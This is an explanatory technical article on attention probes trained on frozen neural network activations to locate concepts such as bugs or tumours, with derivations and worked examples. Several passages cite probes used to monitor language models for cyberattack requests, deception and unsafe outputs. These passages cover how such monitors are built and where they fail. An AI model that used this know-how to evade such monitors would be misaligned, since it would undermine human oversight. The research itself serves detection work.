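# Attention-based attribution for locating learned concepts in frozen neural networks

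## What it means to locate a concept in a frozen network

Attention-based attribution is a family of methods for finding where in an input a trained neural network detects a property. A researcher leaves the network unchanged, trains a small attention layer on the vectors it computes, and reads the layer's attention weights as a map of the input. Each training label applies to a whole input, such as a text that contains a false statement, a tissue slide that contains a tumour, or a program that contains a bug. The labels don't identify which sentence, patch of tissue or line is responsible. Some researchers skip the extra layer and use the attention weights that the network already computes as the map.

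One example is a short Python function that should add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, where Python counts positions from 0.

```
def solution(numbers):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(numbers), 2):
        if numbers[i] % 2 != 0:
            total += numbers[i]
    return total
```

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) includes a language model's failed attempt in which a loop starts at 1 instead of 0, so it visits the wrong half of the list (the variable names above are simpler than the paper's). One failing test is enough to label the function "contains a bug", but not to identify the line a programmer should change. There is some reason to look for that line inside a language model, because on this task a score computed from a model's internals ranked a correct solution above the faulty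 one, while the model's output probability and stated confidence did not.

Even "the bug is on this line" needs a definition. *Where's the Bug?* (Stein, Wayne and colleagues, 2025), which presents a probe for finding bugs, counts a bug as being on a line if rewriting that line alone could remove it. The loop line qualifies, since changing 1 to 0 repairs the function. Taken literally, though, the definition also includes the last line, because one could replace `return total` with a long expression that computes the right answer from scratch. Using the repairs programmers actually made narrows down the lines that count. Defects4J, a standard collection of Java bugs, stores each bug with the commit that fixed it.

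### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, called an activation. A token's place in the sequence is its position. Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, has 26 layers, so a 100-token input produces 2,600 activations. In an image model, the positions are usually square patches, and in work on tissue slides, they are tiles cut from the slide. A concept here is any property that someone can mark as present or absent.

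A probe is a small model that predicts a concept from another model's activations. In Belinkov's (2021) *Probing Classifiers*, the original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output, and a separately trained probe $g$ maps the activations at one layer, $f_l(x)$, to a property $z$ that may be unrelated to the original task. This use of the word "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who compare probes to thermometers placed throughout a model in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They block the probe's training signal from reaching the model, so training the probe does not change the model. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, a linear probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of validation images, while one near the top of the network misclassified 31%.

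The scientific reason for freezing the network is that if training the probe changed it, a successful probe might only show what that training had put there. The other reason is to save computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They point out that the monitored model already computes its activations while it processes a prompt, so only the probe requires extra computation. They estimate that their probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper than using a language model as the classifier.

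Even when the network is frozen, a probe's success does not show that the network has learned the concept, because the probe may have learned it instead. Alain and Bengio found that on handwritten digits even a network with random, untrained weights supplied features that cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. The more powerful the probe, the more it may be working out for itself. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tries to rule this out for probes that predict a reasoning model's final answer. An attention probe reached 87.98% accuracy, against 31.85% for a linear probe and 28.24% for an attention probe trained on random labels, and the paper concludes that the real probe reads out information already in the network. This control is weaker than it sounds because random labels carry no information about the answer, so a probe trained on them will score near chance however much it can compute on its own.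 Belinkov describes a stricter control, in which a probe can do well on the randomised labels by memorising them, and the experimenter subtracts that score from the real one. The difference tends to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones.

### Attention as a weighted sum

A program yields many activations but needs one verdict, so a probe has to combine them. Averaging gives every position an equal say. Attention gives each position a share that depends on its activation. The layer holds a learned vector $q$, the query, and scores position $j$ by the dot product of $q$ with the activation $x_j$. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, and the layer returns the weighted sum:

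$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot x_j)}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot x_i)}, \qquad z = \sum_j a_j x_j$$

Suppose that there are only three positions, that activations have two numbers each, and that $q = (0, 2)$.

| Position | Activation | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total` | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| `1` | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| `return` | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

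The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The weighted sum is (0.33, 0.79), which is the only input to the probe's classifier. Because softmax divides by the total, the weights always add up to one. Even a flawless program therefore gets a map in which at least one position has the largest weight, so the map alone cannot show that a program has a flaw.

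Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use attention internally, on a larger scale. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every pair of positions that sets how much information flows from one to the other. For 100 tokens, that is 10,000 weights per head, of which 4,950 are zero in a model where positions receive information only from themselves and earlier ones. EleutherAI's *attention probes* explains that an attention layer added on top has only one weight per token and head, as if a single learned query were applied to the whole text. The internal weights come from training the network on its own task and affect everything it outputs, while the added layer's weights come from training on the concept and have no effect on the network.

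Researchers have also used this arrangement on images. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses a frozen image encoder with one learned query over its patches. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) reuses, as probes, attention layers that other researchers had designed for image retrieval, image classification and learning from sets.

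In all these cases a weight belongs to an activation, not quite to a word. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, stress that networks mix information between positions, so an attention weight refers to a word in its context. In the example function, the activation at `return` may carry information about the loop by a middle layer.

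### Coarse labels

A coarse label applies to a whole example and is silent on location. The branch of machine learning that deals with such labels is multiple instance learning. Its examples are bags, each bag contains instances, and only the bag has a label. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, whose cases include tissue images cut into patches, state the standard assumption: every instance has a label $y_k$ of 0 or 1 that nobody gets to see, and the bag's label is

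$$Y = \max_k y_k$$

A bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. A negative label therefore provides much more information about the instances than a positive one. If the instances are the six lines of the example function, the label "clean" means that all six are free of bugs, while "contains a bug" rules out only one of the 64 possible patterns of buggy and clean lines, the one with no bugs.

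The assumption suits tumours better than bugs. A patch of tumour is tumour more or less regardless of what surrounds it, but the number 1 in the loop is a mistake only given what the function is supposed to do. Ilse and colleagues also assume that instances have no order and do not depend on each other, which is false for code. Using activations as instances partly solves this problem because each activation already carries context, but this also means that it no longer describes its own token alone. Some bugs also have no instance to find. Ribeiro and colleagues create faulty programs by, among other edits, deleting a statement, which leaves an error that is not at any position in the text. One can still identify the neighbouring line a programmer would edit, but that choice follows a convention about how to repair code.

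Ilse and colleagues say that the positive instances in a positive bag should ideally get high attention weights, but they treat the weights as only a proxy for instance labels. Stein and colleagues likewise only hypothesise that the places most informative for detecting a bug will often be where the bug is.

### Three things a highlighted line may mean

Suppose that a map highlights the loop line of the example. A reader could take this as support for any of these claims:

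- the bug is on that line;
- the probe relied on that line when it classified the program as buggy;
- the frozen network relies on that line for something that it does.

People slide between them easily, and each can be true when the others are false.

The bug can be on the loop line even if no model uses it. In the pair that Ribeiro and colleagues print, the correct solution is a single compact expression, while the faulty one builds up a running total in a loop. A probe that sees enough such pairs could learn to associate running totals with bugs. It would then classify the example correctly because of `total += numbers[i]`, which is not faulty. Matching the programs more closely did not help when Ribeiro and colleagues tried it with pairs that differ only in the fault. On one of their two benchmarks, a direction fitted to such pairs separated them with high accuracy but did not carry over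 to ranking ordinary candidate solutions.

In the same case, the probe relies on a line that contains no bug and may not matter to the network either. Belinkov cites an experiment in which models were trained on data where a property never varied, so the property was useless for the models' task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

The attention weights make the probe's reliance on a position look simpler than it is. In the three-position example, if the classifier uses only the first of the two numbers in the weighted sum, its score is 0.33, with 0.09 from `total` and 0.24 from `return`. The position `1` gets two thirds of the attention but contributes nothing directly. It still affects the score indirectly by taking weight from the other two positions, and deleting it would raise the score to 1.

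A network relies on something only with respect to a particular output. If the model is asked what the example function does, its answer might depend mostly on the function's name. If renaming the function changes the answer, the network relied on the name, even though the bug is elsewhere and a bug probe may have given the name no weight. The evidence for reliance comes from changing something and watching the output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) did this with directions in Gemma-2-2b's activations. They selected the directions that best predict correct or incorrect code separately from the directions they used to change the model's output, and the two sets differed. When they edited the weights so that the model could no longer write one of the output-changing directions, 83.6% of its previously correct solutions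 became incorrect, against 19.0% for a control direction. This is good evidence that the model relied on the direction, but not clearly that it relied on correctness. The edited model often produced only comments or nothing at all, so it may have needed the direction to write any code.

High attention inside the network cannot replace such a test. *The Gate Always Closes* (2026) describes a frozen vision-language model with four extra positions inserted into its input. These positions received 13.5% of the attention from the answer, about 20 times chance. The paper treats them as a sink, where attention collects regardless of content, and holds that attention to them is not evidence for or against their use.

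### Plausible and faithful

Much of the vocabulary for discussing these explanations comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. To show how much the two can differ, they describe a hypothetical system whose heat-maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these maps, because an implausible map warns them of an error, even though the maps don't reflect how the model decided.

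Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement and human-made labels cannot test faithfulness, because both bring in what people think the model *should* have used. Comparing a map with the lines that programmers fixed fairly tests whether the map finds bugs, but not what the probe or the network relied on. EleutherAI's remark that probe weights are "sometimes illuminating", as when they fall on gender-related words in a set of biographies, is also a judgement of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input where it fails.

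Probing a frozen network involves two models, the network and the probe, so we need to specify which one an attribution map is faithful to. A map can correctly show what drove the probe's output and still be quite wrong about the network. Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights are faithful even to the model that computes them.

### Places in the network

So far "where" has meant a place in the input, but it can also mean a place in the network, such as the layer at which a concept becomes readable or the attention head that moves the information. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a vision-language model that lists the panels of an image showing a requested shape, and trains probes on the activation at the comma after each item. The probes identified the panel just written in 94.0% of cases at layer 12 and 100% at layer 18, and the panel the model would write next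 in 98.0% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 20. At layer 21, one group of heads directed 51.6% of its image attention to the next panel and 3.9% to the panel already written. A map over the text that highlighted the comma would mark the right activation, but a reader who took the activation to be about punctuation would be wrong, because it carries information about the panels.

An attention head does not necessarily correspond to one concept. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers describe an early-layer head that helps track the width of a line by counting characters since the last line break. The same head also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and the pieces of long words that the tokenizer has split.

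## How an attention probe learns where to look from coarse labels

An attention probe starts with no information about where a concept is in a text, and labels such as "contains a bug" don't provide any. Training still often makes the probe's attention weights very uneven, because giving some positions more weight improves the prediction for the whole text. A short calculation shows which positions gain weight.

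### The one-head probe

Suppose that a frozen network computes activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ at one layer for a text with $n$ positions. The simplest attention probe consists of a query $q$, a value vector $v$ and a single number $b$, all of them learned. The query gives scores and attention weights in the way already described, and $v$ and $b$ turn these into an output $f$:

$$s_i = q \cdot h_i, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{softmax}(s)_i, \qquad u_i = v \cdot h_i, \qquad f = \sum_i a_i u_i + b$$

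The value $u_i$ is what position $i$ contributes, with positive values being evidence that the concept is present and negative values that it is absent. The sigmoid function turns $f$ into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. Summing the weighted activations before multiplying by $v$ gives the same $f$. On Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers each, the probe has 8,193 parameters.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) introduced this probe, which played a secondary role in the paper. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) then compared it with other ways of combining positions. One alternative, the "softmax probe", weights each position by the probe's own score there, so a single vector serves as both $q$ and $v$. The softmax probe therefore always gives the most weight to the strongest evidence *for* the concept,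 whereas a probe with two separate vectors can give the most weight to a position whose value is zero or negative.

### How one label moves the weights

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$ for a text labelled $y = 1$ and $-\log(1-p)$ for one labelled $y = 0$. Its derivative with respect to $f$ is $p - y$, so a training step raises $f$ on positive texts and lowers it on negative ones, by more the further $p$ is from $y$.

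To see what this does to attention, consider raising the score of one position $i$. Its own weight grows at the rate $a_i(1-a_i)$, and every other weight $a_j$ shrinks at the rate $a_i a_j$. Multiplying each of these changes by the value at its position and adding them up gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i} = a_i u_i - a_i \sum_j a_j u_j = a_i\,(u_i - \bar u), \qquad \bar u = \sum_j a_j u_j$$

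So a higher score at position $i$ raises the output only if the value there is above the weighted average $\bar u$. If the scores could move freely, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ would change them by

$$\Delta s_i = \eta\,(y - p)\,a_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

If four positions have the values 3, 0, 0 and −1 and equal weights of 0.25, their weighted average is 0.5. With $b = 0$ the probability is 0.62, and one step with $\eta = 1$ gives the weights in the last two columns.

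| Position | Value | $\partial f/\partial s_i$ | Weight after a positive label | Weight after a negative label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.625 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.375 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The positive label moves weight to the first position, and $f$ rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The negative label moves weight to the last position, and $f$ falls to 0.19. Neither label specifies a position. On a text without the concept, the largest weight may therefore mark the strongest evidence that the concept is absent, so it would be a mistake to read it as a near miss.

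The factor $a_i$ also scales the derivative. A position with a value of 3 but a weight of 0.001 would have a derivative of about 0.0025 here, 250 times smaller than that of the first position. So once a position has lost most of its weight, training can barely restore it, however informative the position is.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same expression for the attention inside transformers, but with the opposite sign because they write it in terms of the loss. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) proves that this expression has the form of an update rule from reinforcement learning, in which a learner chooses an action more often if it brought more reward than the learner's average choice. The excess over the average is called the "advantage". In the probe, positions take the place of actions.

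### One query for every text

The scores can't actually move freely, because each of them is the product of an activation, which is frozen, and the query, which all positions in all texts share. The derivative for the query adds up the contributions of the positions:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial q} = \sum_i a_i\,(u_i - \bar u)\,h_i$$

A step on one text then changes the score of a position with activation $h_k$, in that text or any other, by

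$$\Delta s_k = \eta\,(y-p)\sum_i a_i\,(u_i-\bar u)\,(h_i \cdot h_k)$$

The dot product $h_i \cdot h_k$ is large when two activations are similar, so the scores of positions with similar activations move together. For example, give the four positions above the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and let $v = (3, -1, 0)$, which produces the same four values. The derivative for the query is (0.625, −0.375, −0.25). Positions 2 and 3 have the same activation, so each one's contribution is added to the other's, and both scores move at a rate of −0.25 instead of −0.125. The score of a token in a different text with the activation (0.8, 0, 0.6) moves at a rate of 0.35, mostly because the token's activation is similar to position 1's.

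This sharing lets a label for a whole text provide information about single positions. Suppose wrong loop bounds produce activations similar to one another across many programs, and `return` statements do too. The `return` statements occur in both buggy and clean programs, so the pushes they receive under the two labels largely cancel. The wrong bounds occur only in programs labeled "contains a bug", so their pushes add up.

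The same would happen to anything else that is more common in the positive texts. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) proves, for a one-layer model, that training leads the attention to select tokens that correlate with the labels. Training also changes the token vectors in that model, which a probe on a frozen network cannot do. A probe trained on coarse labels can learn only what correlates with the label, and whether this leads it to the concept depends on what else the positive texts have in common.

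Researchers sometimes limit which tokens a probe can use so that it doesn't learn a bad correlation. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) train deception probes on pairs of texts that contain the same truncated fact. The system prompt describes the assistant as honest in one text and deceptive in the other. If the probe could use the prompt, it could trivially separate the classes by the words "honest" and "deceptive". Bajwa and Poesio therefore let it use only the tokens of the fact, which are 7 of the 56 tokens in their printed example. This makes the detector better, but it also means that a person has already ruled out attention to seven eighths of the text.

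### The first steps of training

If all values are equal, $u_i - \bar u$ is zero everywhere and the query doesn't change. The probe therefore can't learn where to look until its values differ between positions. EleutherAI avoids this problem by starting with random value vectors and a query of zero. The first predictions then weight all positions equally, but the values already differ.

Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, start $q$, $v$ and $b$ all at zero and work out exactly what happens next. In their model a negative text is pure random noise. A positive text is noise plus a fixed signal vector, added at a few positions that differ from text to text. After the first step the query is still zero, but $v$ has moved towards the average activation of the positive texts and away from that of the negative ones.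 It points only weakly towards the signal, and more weakly the longer the texts are, because averaging dilutes a few informative positions among many. On the second step the query moves as well, in the direction

$$\sum_i a_i\,(u_i - \bar u)\,h_i = C v$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the text's activations. The activations of a positive text vary more along the signal than in other directions, since some positions have it and others don't. Multiplying by $C$ therefore strengthens the signal part of $v$. With enough training texts relative to the size of the activations, the query after this second step lies almost exactly along the line of the signal.

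Attention can work with a much weaker signal than averaging. Barnfield and colleagues show that if the number of informative positions stays fixed while the length $L$ grows, a classifier on the average needs a signal strength of order $\sqrt{L}$, whereas attention with the best possible parameters needs only a little more than $\sqrt{2 \log L}$. For 10,000 positions, $\sqrt{L}$ is 100 and $\sqrt{2 \log L}$ is about 4.3. This advantage depends on the softmax. If a bounded function is applied to each score separately instead, the required strength is again of order $\sqrt{L}$.

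The query can lie along the line of the signal $v$ but point away from it, which gives the informative positions the least weight. Positive texts move the query towards $v$ and negative texts move it away, each in proportion to the error $y - p$. Suppose that one text in five is positive, that 3 of 10 positions in a positive text carry the signal, and that the predictions are still near 0.5. By Barnfield and colleagues' formula, the query then turns towards a signal of strength 6 but away from one of strength 2, because there are four times as many negative texts as positive ones and the weaker signal is not strong enough to offset them.

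When positive texts are in the minority, Barnfield and colleagues propose a larger learning rate for the bias. The bias then quickly lowers all the predictions, which shrinks the errors on negative texts and increases those on positive ones. They stop updating the query after the second step, so their result doesn't show whether longer training would reverse the query's direction.

Longer training may not always correct a probe that attends to the wrong positions. Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop in transformers, where attention moves to helpful positions and the vectors there adapt to how they are used, which attracts more attention. A probe's activations are fixed, but part of the loop can still run through $v$, which changes by $\eta\,(y-p)\sum_i a_i h_i$. Positions with high attention weights dominate that sum, so on positive texts $v$ moves towards their activations, their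 values rise, and they gain more weight. Agarwal and colleagues also report that attention often settles early while the values keep changing. If probes do the same, the attention map may mostly reflect whatever first separated the two classes.

*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) finds that gradient descent on the query vector often converges to a local optimum, so the tokens it selects need not be the best ones. The query also keeps getting longer during training. Lengthening the query does not change how the positions rank, but it concentrates the weights. In the example with the tokens `total`, `1` and `return`, doubling the query's length raises the weight on `1` from 0.67 to 0.87. I would not treat a sharp map as a sign of confidence, because sharpness depends partly on when training stopped and on how strongly weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, limited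 the query's length.

### Variants of the design

Researchers have varied how the probe computes its scores, how many sets of weights it has, and what it does with the weighted sums. In the table, $k$ indexes the heads or queries, $w$ is a learned vector, $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

| Design | Score of position $i$ | What follows the weighting |
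|---|---|---|
| One head | $q \cdot h_i$ | one weighted sum of values |
| Ilse and colleagues, plain | $w \cdot \tanh(A h_i)$ | a classifier on the weighted sum |
| Ilse and colleagues, gated | $w \cdot (\tanh(A h_i) \odot \mathrm{sigmoid}(B h_i))$ | the same |
| EleutherAI | $q_k \cdot h_i + r_k\, i$ | the heads' outputs added up |
| Kramár and colleagues | $q_k \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(h_i)$ | the heads' outputs added up |
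| Efficient probing | $q_k \cdot h_i$ | the queries' sums joined into one vector, then a linear classifier |

The derivative $a_i(u_i - \bar u)$ has the same form in all of these designs and applies to each head separately. If a classifier follows the weighted sum, $u_i$ is the effect on the classifier's output of adding a little of position $i$ to that sum. The designs differ in which parameters training updates to change the scores.

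The two-layer score of Ilse and colleagues is the oldest of these designs and among the more flexible. It can favour positions that have exactly one of two features over positions that have both or neither, which a linear score cannot do because it only ranks positions along one direction. They added the gate because tanh is almost a straight line between −1 and 1, which they feared would limit what the layer could learn. They trained the attention layer together with the network that produces the image features, so when attention cannot find the concept, training can change the features until it does. This is not possible with a probe on a frozen network.

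EleutherAI's probe uses several heads, each with its own query and value vector, and adds a position bias equal to a learned number $r_k$ times the token's position index. With $r_k = 0.1$ and equal activations, a token receives about 148 times the weight of a token 50 places before it. If the bias is infinite, only the last token receives any weight. A large weight may therefore reflect a token's position more than what the network computed there.

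In the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues first pass every activation through a small neural network, the MLP in the table, which all the heads share. The MLP processes each position separately, so each weight still belongs to one position. They found that softmax weighting produced too many false positives on long inputs, and note that a weighted average dilutes harmful content that takes up a small part of a long text. A token whose score is 5 above all the others gets 60% of the weight among 100 other tokens, but 1.5% among 10,000. Their MultiMax probe avoids this by taking each head's highest value in the text. Another version averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window. Either change can be made after training, but the rule that produces the prediction then differs from the rule that produced the weights.

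Efficient probing, from *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, removes redundant parameters from standard multi-head attention, which multiplies the activations by a key matrix $W_k$ before comparing them with a query. Since $(W_k h_i) \cdot q_k$ equals $h_i \cdot (W_k^\top q_k)$, and $W_k^\top q_k$ is a vector as long as an activation, the probe can learn that vector directly. For activations with 768 numbers and eight queries, the scores then take 6,144 parameters instead of 590,592. If the key matrix is dropped but the queries keep their usual shorter length, each query is compared with only an eighth of every activation, and accuracy falls noticeably. On image classification, efficient probing beat both linear probes and earlier attention probes, and its queries tend to give more weight to the object than to the background.

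Two older image methods in the same comparison differ more from the one-head probe. SimPool computes its query from the average of the image's patches, so each image gets a different query. DELF replaces the softmax with a function applied to each patch separately, so its weights need not add up to one. Unlike the maps of the other designs, a DELF map can in principle be low everywhere.

### When learned attention loses to averaging

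Setting the query to zero turns a one-head attention probe into a mean probe, which gives every position the same weight. The best attention probe therefore cannot have a higher training loss than the best mean probe, ignoring penalties on the parameters. In practice, though, attention probes quite often do worse than mean probes on new data or stop improving in training before they reach their lowest possible loss.

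EleutherAI compared attention probes with mean probes on activations from two small Gemma models, using datasets that range from professional biographies to jailbreak prompts. The one-head attention probe did better than the mean probe on some datasets and worse on others. The choice of optimiser may partly explain the worse results, because EleutherAI trained the attention probes with AdamW, while mean probes do better with LBFGS, a method suited to small, smooth problems. However, the one-head results were also mixed against mean probes trained with AdamW. With eight heads, attention probes beat the mean probes on most datasets, and always beat those trained with AdamW. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight.

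On a second collection of datasets, *Neurons in a Haystack*, even an attention probe with one head did better than averaging. The strong baseline there was a probe on the last token alone, and eight heads did not clearly beat it. EleutherAI's attention probe is equivalent to the last-token probe when its position bias is infinite, so if it does worse, the cause must be training or overfitting.

Adding heads also spreads out the attention weights. EleutherAI measures the spread by dividing the entropy of the weights by the entropy of equal weights. This ratio is 1 when all positions have the same weight and 0 when one position has all the weight. For the weights 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, it is 0.76. On most datasets, the ratio rose from one head to two, and again from two to eight. The eight-head probe is more accurate but harder to use for locating a concept, because it produces eight attention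 maps, each more diffuse on average than the one-head probe's single map. EleutherAI's example of attention falling on gender-related words in biographies came from a one-head probe.

Imbalanced labels can also hurt attention probes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes to predict whether a safety classifier would call a model's answer unsafe, which it did for only a small share of answers. A one-head attention probe was consistently much worse than a matching mean probe. They suspected that imbalance hurts the attention probe more because it has to learn which tokens to use as well as what they mean, and the rare class gives it little training signal for finding the relevant tokens. Giving the two classes equal influence substantially helped the attention probe but did not help the mean probe overall,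 which is decent evidence for their explanation.

The derivatives suggest how class imbalance might hinder learning. Once the bias has settled, the predictions are close to $\pi$, the share of positive texts. The errors on positive texts then add up to a total proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, and so do those on negative texts. This product is 0.25 for balanced classes and 0.0475 if 5% of the texts are positive. AdamW rescales its steps, so the smaller total does not by itself prevent learning. The larger problem may be that at 5%, only 30 of the 600 training texts in this experiment would be positive. Even if those texts were weighted more heavily, the probe would have only 30 examples from which to learn where unsafe content looks different.

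However, neither balancing nor stronger weight decay closed the gap. Bakker and Louizos also described each token by its distances to 600 reference examples instead of its ordinary activations, so that a probe could carry over from one language model to another. On ordinary activations, their attention probe performed nearly as well as the mean probe. They conclude that the failure is specific to combining attention with these distance features, and they leave its cause open. The result is a reason to be careful with skewed labels, but it does not show that attention probes on ordinary activations fail when positives are rare.

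Nor does it mean that one should discard negative examples to balance the classes. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compared balanced training sets with sets that kept many negatives. With 1 to 10 positive examples, the five best probes did better with the extra negatives, by 0.045 AUC on a dataset of spam emails and 0.055 on the MASK dataset. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive above a random negative.) With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage shrank to 0.000 and 0.007. The two findings are compatible if one keeps all the negatives and gives the positives more weight in the loss.

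How well attention works also depends on the network and the concept. Bajwa and Poesio tested last-token, mean and attention probes for deception, high stakes and sycophancy on one language model, and the best choice varied with the behaviour and the data. In *WildFin* (2026), a video dataset for recognising fish behaviour, attention beat averaging on nearly all the frozen networks. The exception was V-JEPA-2-L, on which averaging did substantially better. The proposed explanation is that this network's training encourages it to spread information over many positions, so a probe that concentrates on a few of them discards much of the useful information. If that is right, the network may represent the concept well even though there is no small set of positions for an attention map to highlight.

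## How a trained probe is turned into a score for each position

A trained one-head attention probe computes an attention weight $a_i$ and a value $u_i$ for every position, but a map shows only one number per position. Researchers usually plot the weight and discard the value. Other scores from the same probe can rank a different position highest, and they can differ in whether they count a position for or against the concept.

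### Five scores from one probe

Suppose a text has three positions, A, B and C, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 0.1, 4 and −2. If the bias is zero, the output is $f = 0.06 + 1.2 - 0.2 = 1.06$, so the probe classifies the text as containing the concept.

| Score | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | $a_i$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value | $u_i$ | 0.1 | 4 | −2 |
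| Signed contribution | $a_i u_i$ | 0.06 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Gradient | $a_i(u_i - f)$ | −0.58 | 0.88 | −0.31 |
| Removal effect | $a_i(u_i - f)/(1 - a_i)$ | −1.44 | 1.26 | −0.34 |

A ranks first only by attention weight. The signed contributions add up to the output. A receives 60% of the attention but contributes only about 6% of the output.

The value is what the probe would output if the text had only that position, because softmax gives a lone position a weight of 1. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early et al., 2022) applies the same idea to models of any design by passing each instance through the model alone. This score doesn't reflect how much the probe used the position. A position with a value of 9 and a weight of 0.001 would have the highest score on the map while adding only 0.009 to the output. Values at such positions are also less reliable, since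 training fits the value vector mostly to positions with high weights.

### What changes when a position is removed

Removing position $i$ leaves the exponentials of the other positions unchanged. Their weights keep the same ratios and grow by the factor $1/(1-a_i)$, so that they add up to one again. With zero bias, the new output and the removal effect are

$$f_{\text{without } i} = \frac{f - a_i u_i}{1 - a_i}, \qquad f - f_{\text{without } i} = \frac{a_i\,(u_i - f)}{1 - a_i}$$

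If the bias is not zero, $f - b$ replaces $f$ on the right-hand side of the removal effect formula. Removing A raises the output from 1.06 to 2.5, even though A's contribution is positive, because A is weak evidence for the concept and takes up attention that would otherwise go mostly to B. Removing B lowers the output to −0.2, which reverses the probe's prediction.

The contribution and the removal effect have opposite signs whenever a value lies between zero and the weighted average. Both are correct, but they measure different changes. The contribution is the change from setting a position's value to zero while keeping its weight, whereas the removal effect also includes redistributing that weight to the other positions. Setting the whole activation to zero gives a third result, because the position's score becomes 0, which still leaves it with some weight. If the scores of A, B and C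 are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, zeroing A's activation leaves A with a weight of 0.2 and gives an output of 2.0.

Removal effects understate evidence that occurs more than once. Suppose that two positions each have a value of 4 and a weight of 0.45, and a third has a value of 0 and a weight of 0.1. The output is 3.6. Removing either piece of evidence lowers it by only 0.33, but removing both lowers it by 3.6. For a group of positions $S$ with total weight $A_S$ and weighted average value $\bar u_S$, the effect is

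$$f - f_{\text{without } S} = \frac{A_S\,(\bar u_S - f)}{1 - A_S}$$

Most models need a new run for each removed instance, which is slow for tissue slides with more than 10,000 patches. A one-head probe needs only one run, because the formula uses numbers the probe has already computed. But the formula removes a position only from the probe. The network computed B's activation with A in the text, so finding out how that activation changes without A requires running the network again.

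The gradient in the table is the quantity that moved the attention weights during training, and for small weights it is almost the same as the removal effect. A more common gradient score, "gradient × input", multiplies each activation by the output's gradient with respect to that activation. For a one-head probe with attention scores $s_i$ and zero bias, this gives

$$h_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i} = a_i u_i + s_i\, a_i\,(u_i - f)$$

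The extra term makes this score depend on something that does not affect the prediction. Suppose all activations share a component that adds 2 to every attention score and nothing to any value. Softmax cancels the 2, so the weights and the output stay the same, but gradient × input changes from −0.97 to −2.12 for A and from 2.17 to 3.93 for B.

### What an attention weight leaves out

An attention weight has no sign, so it does not show whether a patch counts for or against a class. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, give the example of normal tissue that looks like cancer. A model may have to attend to this tissue to rule cancer out, and the tissue then looks the same on the attention map as a tumour. With more than two classes, a high weight also does not show which class the patch supports.

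Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, measured how much it matters that attention weights have no sign. They made bags of handwritten digits and labelled a bag positive if it contained more distinct digits from 4, 6 and 8 than from 5, 7 and 9. An attention model classified these bags with an AUC of 0.97. They then tested whether the highest scores on a map picked out the digits that supported the label and the lowest scores the digits that opposed it. Attention weights got 0.45, barely above the 0.42 for random scores, while passing each digit through the model alone got 0.89. Attention weights cannot identify opposing digits, because a low weight marks a digit the model ignored, but anyone who reads an attention map as a map of evidence assumes that they can.

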